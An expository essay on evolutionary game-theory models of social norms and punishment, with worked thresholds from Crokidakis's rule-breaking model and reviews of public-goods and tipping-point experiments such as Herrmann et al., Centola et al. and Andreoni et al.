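Most published diagrams start every strategy at an equal share. This is the wrong starting point for asking how a norm first arose, because punishers must have been rare then. In Salahshour's model with r = 5, m = 5 and α = 0.5, an equal start leads to enforced contribution. But a lone punishing contributor among plain defectors earns −1.44 while each defector earns 0, and it leaves about a quarter as many imitators as a defector does. The diagram therefore does not show how the first punishers could have spread. Explaining that requires another mechanism, such as the option to leave the game or the signalling that Boyd, Gintis and Bowles studied.

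Most people in a society with a history already follow one pattern, so an equal start is just as unsuitable there. The natural start is the existing norm plus a few deviants, and the relevant lines in the phase diagram are the stability limits.

Strangers in a laboratory may come closest to a population without a history, but even they bring habits, such as the willingness to contribute without punishment that Alsobay and colleagues observed.

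### Why restoring a penalty may not restore the norm

In the first version of Crokidakis's model of rule-breaking, people compare what they gain by breaking a rule with what they gain by following it. If d is the share of rule-breakers, a rule-breaker's payoff is

B − pF − s(1 − d).

B is the benefit of breaking the rule, p the chance of a fine, F the size of the fine and s the strength of other people's disapproval. Someone who follows the rule gets −C + R(1 − d), where C is the cost of complying, R the value of a good reputation and d the share of people who break the rule. Disapproval and reputation both matter less as d rises, and s + R measures the strength of this social feedback.

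If everyone complies, a first rule-breaker gains B + C − pF but loses s + R. Compliance is therefore stable as long as p is above (B + C − s − R)/F. If everyone breaks the rule, disapproval and reputation have vanished, and a first person to comply gains only if p is above (B + C)/F. With Crokidakis's values for the other parameters (B = 1, C = 0.2 and F = 5), social feedback changes one limit and leaves the other where it was:

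| Social feedback s + R | Compliance collapses if the chance of a fine falls below | Compliance returns if it rises above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 12% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 24% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 24% |

Strong disapproval protects an existing norm but does not help restore one that has disappeared. It also widens the gap between the enforcement needed to maintain a norm and the enforcement needed to restore it.

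Suppose s + R is 0.9, the chance of a fine is 15% and nearly everyone complies. The authorities cut the chance to 5%, and rule-breaking spreads. If they return to 15% while fewer than half the people are breaking the rule, compliance recovers. Once more than half are breaking it, 15% is no longer enough. The authorities then have to raise the chance of a fine above 24%, or raise the fine from 5 to more than 8, and keep it there until most people comply again, when they can return to the original penalty.

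An authority watching the share of rule-breakers could easily wait too long, because the share would change little for the first three quarters of the time available to act. In the equation, the share takes about 30 units of time to grow from 1% to 10%, but only about 9 more to reach half.

In the second version of the model, where rule-breaking becomes less attractive as it spreads, returning to the old penalty does restore the old behaviour. At a 10% chance of a fine, half the people break the rule whether enforcement has been rising or falling. Forecasting the effect of a restored penalty therefore requires knowing whether rule-breaking becomes more or less attractive as it spreads.

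Crokidakis links the second version to field experiments in which graffiti or litter made people more likely to break other rules, though not everyone did. These experiments are weak evidence about the feedback because they measured how people first responded to disorder, while the two versions differ in the state the population reaches after people have responded to one another for a long time.

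### The same game in sixteen cities

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) is the best-known comparison of real populations. In the study, 1,120 students in 16 cities played the same public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. The groups stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten in which a player could spend one token to take three from another member.

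Someone who kept all 20 tokens gained 12 by doing so. Contributing everything was therefore the better choice only if the others together spent over four tokens more on punishing a free-rider than on punishing a full contributor. Average contributions show how differently this worked out:

| City | Tokens contributed without punishment | Tokens contributed with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
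| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in all the cities punished free-riders to a fairly similar extent. Antisocial punishment, meaning punishment of someone who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, varied much more between cities. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Revenge is a likely motive, because players who paid fines in one round punished more antisocially in the next.

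Some of these results are what one would expect if the game had several stable norms. When players could punish, contributions held steady or rose, but at very different levels in different cities. The gap between the highest and lowest city was 12.3 tokens with punishment and 6.6 without. Among groups with equal amounts of punishment, those that contributed one token more in the first round also contributed about 0.8 tokens more on average in the later rounds.

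But if there were a threshold, two groups that start slightly above and slightly below it should end much further apart than they began, and a slope of 0.8 means that gaps shrank a little on average. A straight-line regression could hide a jump, so this doesn't rule out a threshold. Some groups may also have started high and stayed high because people in different cities expect different things of strangers. Antisocial punishment was stronger in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against things like tax evasion, which suggests that players already differed before the game began. The study therefore establishes large differences between populations but cannot separate their causes.

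Antisocial punishment is not evidence for enforced non-contribution either. In the cities where it was most common, players punished high contributors about as harshly as free-riders. In Salahshour's model, defectors who punish can enforce non-contribution only if contributors end up worse off than defectors. Fines that fall equally on everyone don't change the advantage of free-riding.

### Letting people choose their sanctions

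A cleaner test lets players from one population choose between systems. In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players choose between a public goods game with sanctions and one without. Most first chose the game without sanctions, but within a few rounds the majority had moved to the one with sanctions, apparently because it paid better. The experiment shows a population leaving one system for another, but it doesn't show that each system could have lasted.

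Zhang, Li and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, added a punishment fund and the option to stay out. They divided 238 students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14, who played 50 rounds. Contributing cost 1, and the other players in the same game shared three times that amount. A peer punisher paid 0.5 to fine a defector 1. A pool punisher paid 0.5 in advance, and each such payment cost every offender 1. The fund fined only non-contributors in half the groups, and also fined second-order free-riders in the other half.

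In the first round of both treatments, just over half the players chose peer punishment and about a third chose the fund. When the fund spared second-order free-riders, its share fell to 19% by the last round and no group settled on it. When it fined them, its share rose to 63% and six of the nine groups settled on it. Players contributed in an average of 88% of decisions in these nine groups, compared with 49% in the other nine. Because Zhang and colleagues assigned players to groups at random, the rule about second-order free-riders probably caused these differences. This agrees with the prediction by Sigmund and colleagues.

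The three remaining groups in the second half settled on peer punishment. They had the same rules and the same kind of players as the six that chose the fund, so this is the best evidence from these punishment experiments that one set of payoffs can support more than one lasting system. The evidence isn't conclusive, because peer punishment was slowly declining in both halves and very few of the players who chose it punished anyone. In a much longer experiment, these three groups might also have moved to the fund.

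The experiment also does not explain how the first fund could arise, because the players began above the threshold at which paying into it was worthwhile. That threshold was two co-players who paid, since joining the fund and contributing cost 1.5 in total. A third of a group of 13 is more than four people, and almost everyone who chose the stricter fund paid into it.

Zhang and colleagues also checked how people learned. Of 2,850 switches between strategies, 71% were to a strategy that had just earned more in the player's own group, which supports the models' assumption that people copy strategies with higher payoffs. But the design encouraged players to copy recent winners, as Salahshour's players do, because it showed them the latest round's payoffs and gave them 15 seconds to decide.

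### Tipping points in the laboratory

To measure a threshold, an experimenter must vary the size of a minority. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) did this with 194 people in ten online groups in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. In each round, players met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

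In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31%, most of the others adopted it. One of the groups that failed had only one fewer confederate than a group that succeeded.

Chance variation in what players remember can explain why confederates need to be only about a quarter of the group, even though an ordinary player would be indifferent between the two names only when half the group used each. Suppose each ordinary player uses the name that most of her last 12 partners used, and tosses a coin if there is a tie. When 25% of partners use the new name, there is about a 3% chance that it has the majority in her memory or that it ties and wins the coin toss. She then uses it for a while, so other players encounter it slightly more often. With 20% confederates, this process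 stops when between 1% and 2% of the other players have switched. Above about 24%, it continues until nearly everyone has switched. Centola and colleagues reach almost the same figure, 24.3%, in simulations of large populations.

The experiment therefore shows a threshold and that a population can keep either of two equally good conventions. It is weaker evidence about cooperation, because nobody could free-ride, players did not punish one another, and the confederates never gave up, whereas rare punishers in the models do. Centola and colleagues also stress that the 25% threshold is not universal. In their model, it rises with the length of people's memories.

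*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studies something closer to a norm with sanctions. Its 1,020 participants formed 54 societies, most of them with 20 members. In each period, players met in pairs and chose blue or green. Everybody at first earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. The payoffs then changed for one player at a time to favour green, until blue was worse for nearly everyone. Players who failed to match their partner paid a penalty, which was larger the more people had chosen the other colour.

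The design fixes the threshold in advance. Let q be the share of people who choose green, b the extra benefit of green and p the largest penalty. If the penalty is proportional to the share on the other side, a player expects to lose p(1 − q)² by choosing green and pq² by choosing blue. The difference is p(1 − 2q), which equals b at

q = 0.5 − 0.5 b/p.

Andreoni and colleagues set this threshold at 43%, 30% or 23% by changing b and p. None of the six societies with a 43% threshold abandoned blue, but all six with a 30% threshold did, as did five of the six with a 23% threshold. This fits the prediction that a society will reach its threshold unaided only if the threshold is below about 35%, because otherwise too few people are willing to go first. Their model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of 24 societies, and it also did well on societies whose data they had not used to fit it.

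Six more societies with a threshold of 43% had the same payoffs as the six that stayed with blue, but their players also took part in a poll on which colour they preferred. Five of these societies switched to green. Either colour could therefore become the norm at these payoffs, depending on what players expected of one another. Of all the experiments described here, this is the clearest evidence for a threshold and for multistability.

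The remaining gap is in who pays for the sanctions, because the penalty followed automatically from a mismatch and nobody could leave the punishing to others. In one treatment, players chose the size of the penalty themselves and set it high enough to put the threshold at 40% on average. Only one of six societies changed its norm. According to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a summary by the same team, people who still preferred blue chose high penalties first. Those who would have gained from change then did the same, to avoid the cost of a messy transition.

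### Do people punish more when others do?

In the simplest models a punisher imposes the same fine however many others punish. Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2020), in *Conditional punishment*, tested whether people behave this way, using 999 participants who played a single round in pairs. Each player either cooperated or defected, and could then spend up to ten points on punishing a partner who had defected. Each point spent took three from the partner. Players stated in advance how much they would punish depending on how much an earlier group had cooperated, or had punished. That group's behaviour did not affect the players' earnings.

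Many people punished the same amount whatever the earlier group had done, or did not punish at all. Others punished much more when the earlier group had punished or cooperated more. Those who responded to its punishment spent 0.8 points on punishment on average when it had not punished and 6.5 when it had punished to the maximum. Those who responded to its cooperation spent 1.6 points when almost everyone had defected and 6.3 when almost everyone had cooperated.

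Suppose we multiply both the fine of 0.5 and the punishing cost of 0.2 in the five-player game by the share of punishers. A lone punisher then loses only 0.4 relative to the defectors around her, instead of 1.2, because she hardly punishes. But the threshold rises from 43% to 55%, because punishers in a divided population are too lenient. The first punishers would lose less under such a norm, but it would break down sooner if the share of punishers fell.

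Li, Molleman and van Dolder explore the consequences in a model where each person has a fixed way of punishing. If mistakes are very rare, cooperation prevails in the long run when the share who always punish plus half the share who punish conditionally exceeds one half. If 30% always punish, for example, more than 40% must punish conditionally. The experiment shows that people have the kind of mutual reinforcement that can produce several norms and a threshold, but it shows neither of these outcomes because it contains no lasting groups.

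### Does competition between groups decide?

Some researchers accept that many norms are stable and argue that competition between groups selects among them. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson, 2003) gives an influential version of this argument. Contributors do worse than defectors in the same group by an amount that does not depend on how rare defectors are. But the disadvantage of punishers relative to second-order free-riders shrinks as defectors disappear. Even weak competition between groups can therefore be enough to preserve punishment, although it could not preserve contribution without punishment.

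The argument needs groups to remain different. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, simulated 500 groups of 100 people with two behaviours, each of which did better where it was common. People occasionally copied someone from another group. When payoffs had little influence on copying, the groups became similar, and only about 20% of the variation in behaviour lay between them. When payoffs had much more influence, about 80% did.

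Laurent Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and colleagues had challenged this view with models in which cultural learning can make cooperation harder to evolve. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich reply that those models assume learning is too weak, or mixing too thorough, for groups to keep separate norms. They argue that the disagreement is about facts, and point to new practices that spread through whole communities within a generation. Such examples make fast learning plausible, but their argument also depends on slow mixing between groups, and the rate of mixing surely varies between societies.

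If groups compete on how well their members live, the payoffs in the models give a ranking of norms. In Salahshour's model with r = 6, each person earns 4 under enforced contribution, 0 with no norm and −1 under enforced non-contribution, so groups that enforce non-contribution should disappear first.

Groups can also influence each other when people copy neighbours across a border. The norm with the lower threshold then spreads, whether or not it makes anyone better off. In the five-player game, even enforced contribution that benefits nobody (r = 0) would spread into free-riding groups if the fine were above 0.7.

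Competition between groups is best used to predict which norms become common across many groups over a long time. A single population still needs a conditional forecast, because it may keep a harmful norm for as long as no rival group displaces it or sets an example. The argument from competition also assumes multistability, since without several stable norms the groups would have no lasting differences in norms for competition to act on.

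### Measuring payoffs and thresholds outside the laboratory

Researchers set the payoffs in the experiments, but in a real population they don't know in advance what people gain by breaking a rule or lose when a neighbour disapproves. Andreoni and colleagues point out that historical data clearly document sudden changes but can't be used to identify a model that could have predicted them. They mention the closing of the gender gap in American higher education in the early 1970s, which surprised even knowledgeable observers.

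Small errors in the payoffs can change the forecast when a population is near a threshold. In the five-player game, if the true fine could be up to 20% below or above 0.5, the threshold could be anywhere from 37.5% to 50% punishers. A community with 80% punishers is above that whole range, but one with 45% could be on either side of the threshold, so the model can't reliably predict its norm.

Crokidakis suggests inferring a model's parameters from transitions that have actually occurred. One transition is not enough to determine them. Suppose compliance collapsed when the chance of a fine fell below 6%, and the fine was 5. This fixes only the difference between the private gain from rule-breaking, B + C, and the social feedback, s + R, at 0.3. The gain could be 1.2 and the feedback 0.9, in which case compliance returns above 24%, or they could be 0.5 and 0.2, in which case it returns above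 10%. The collapse would look the same in both cases, so the authorities could not use it to work out how much enforcement would restore compliance. They would also have to see a recovery, or measure either the gain or the feedback separately.

The current mix is also hard to observe while everyone follows the norm. A community's response to occasional violations gives some information, and questions like those of Li, Molleman and van Dolder, with real money at stake, could give more. Neither method requires knowing the payoffs. If violations are rare and regularly punished, the community is probably well inside the basin of its norm, and it is reasonable to predict that the norm will survive small shocks. Predicting how large a shock it could survive requires knowing the threshold, and therefore the payoffs.
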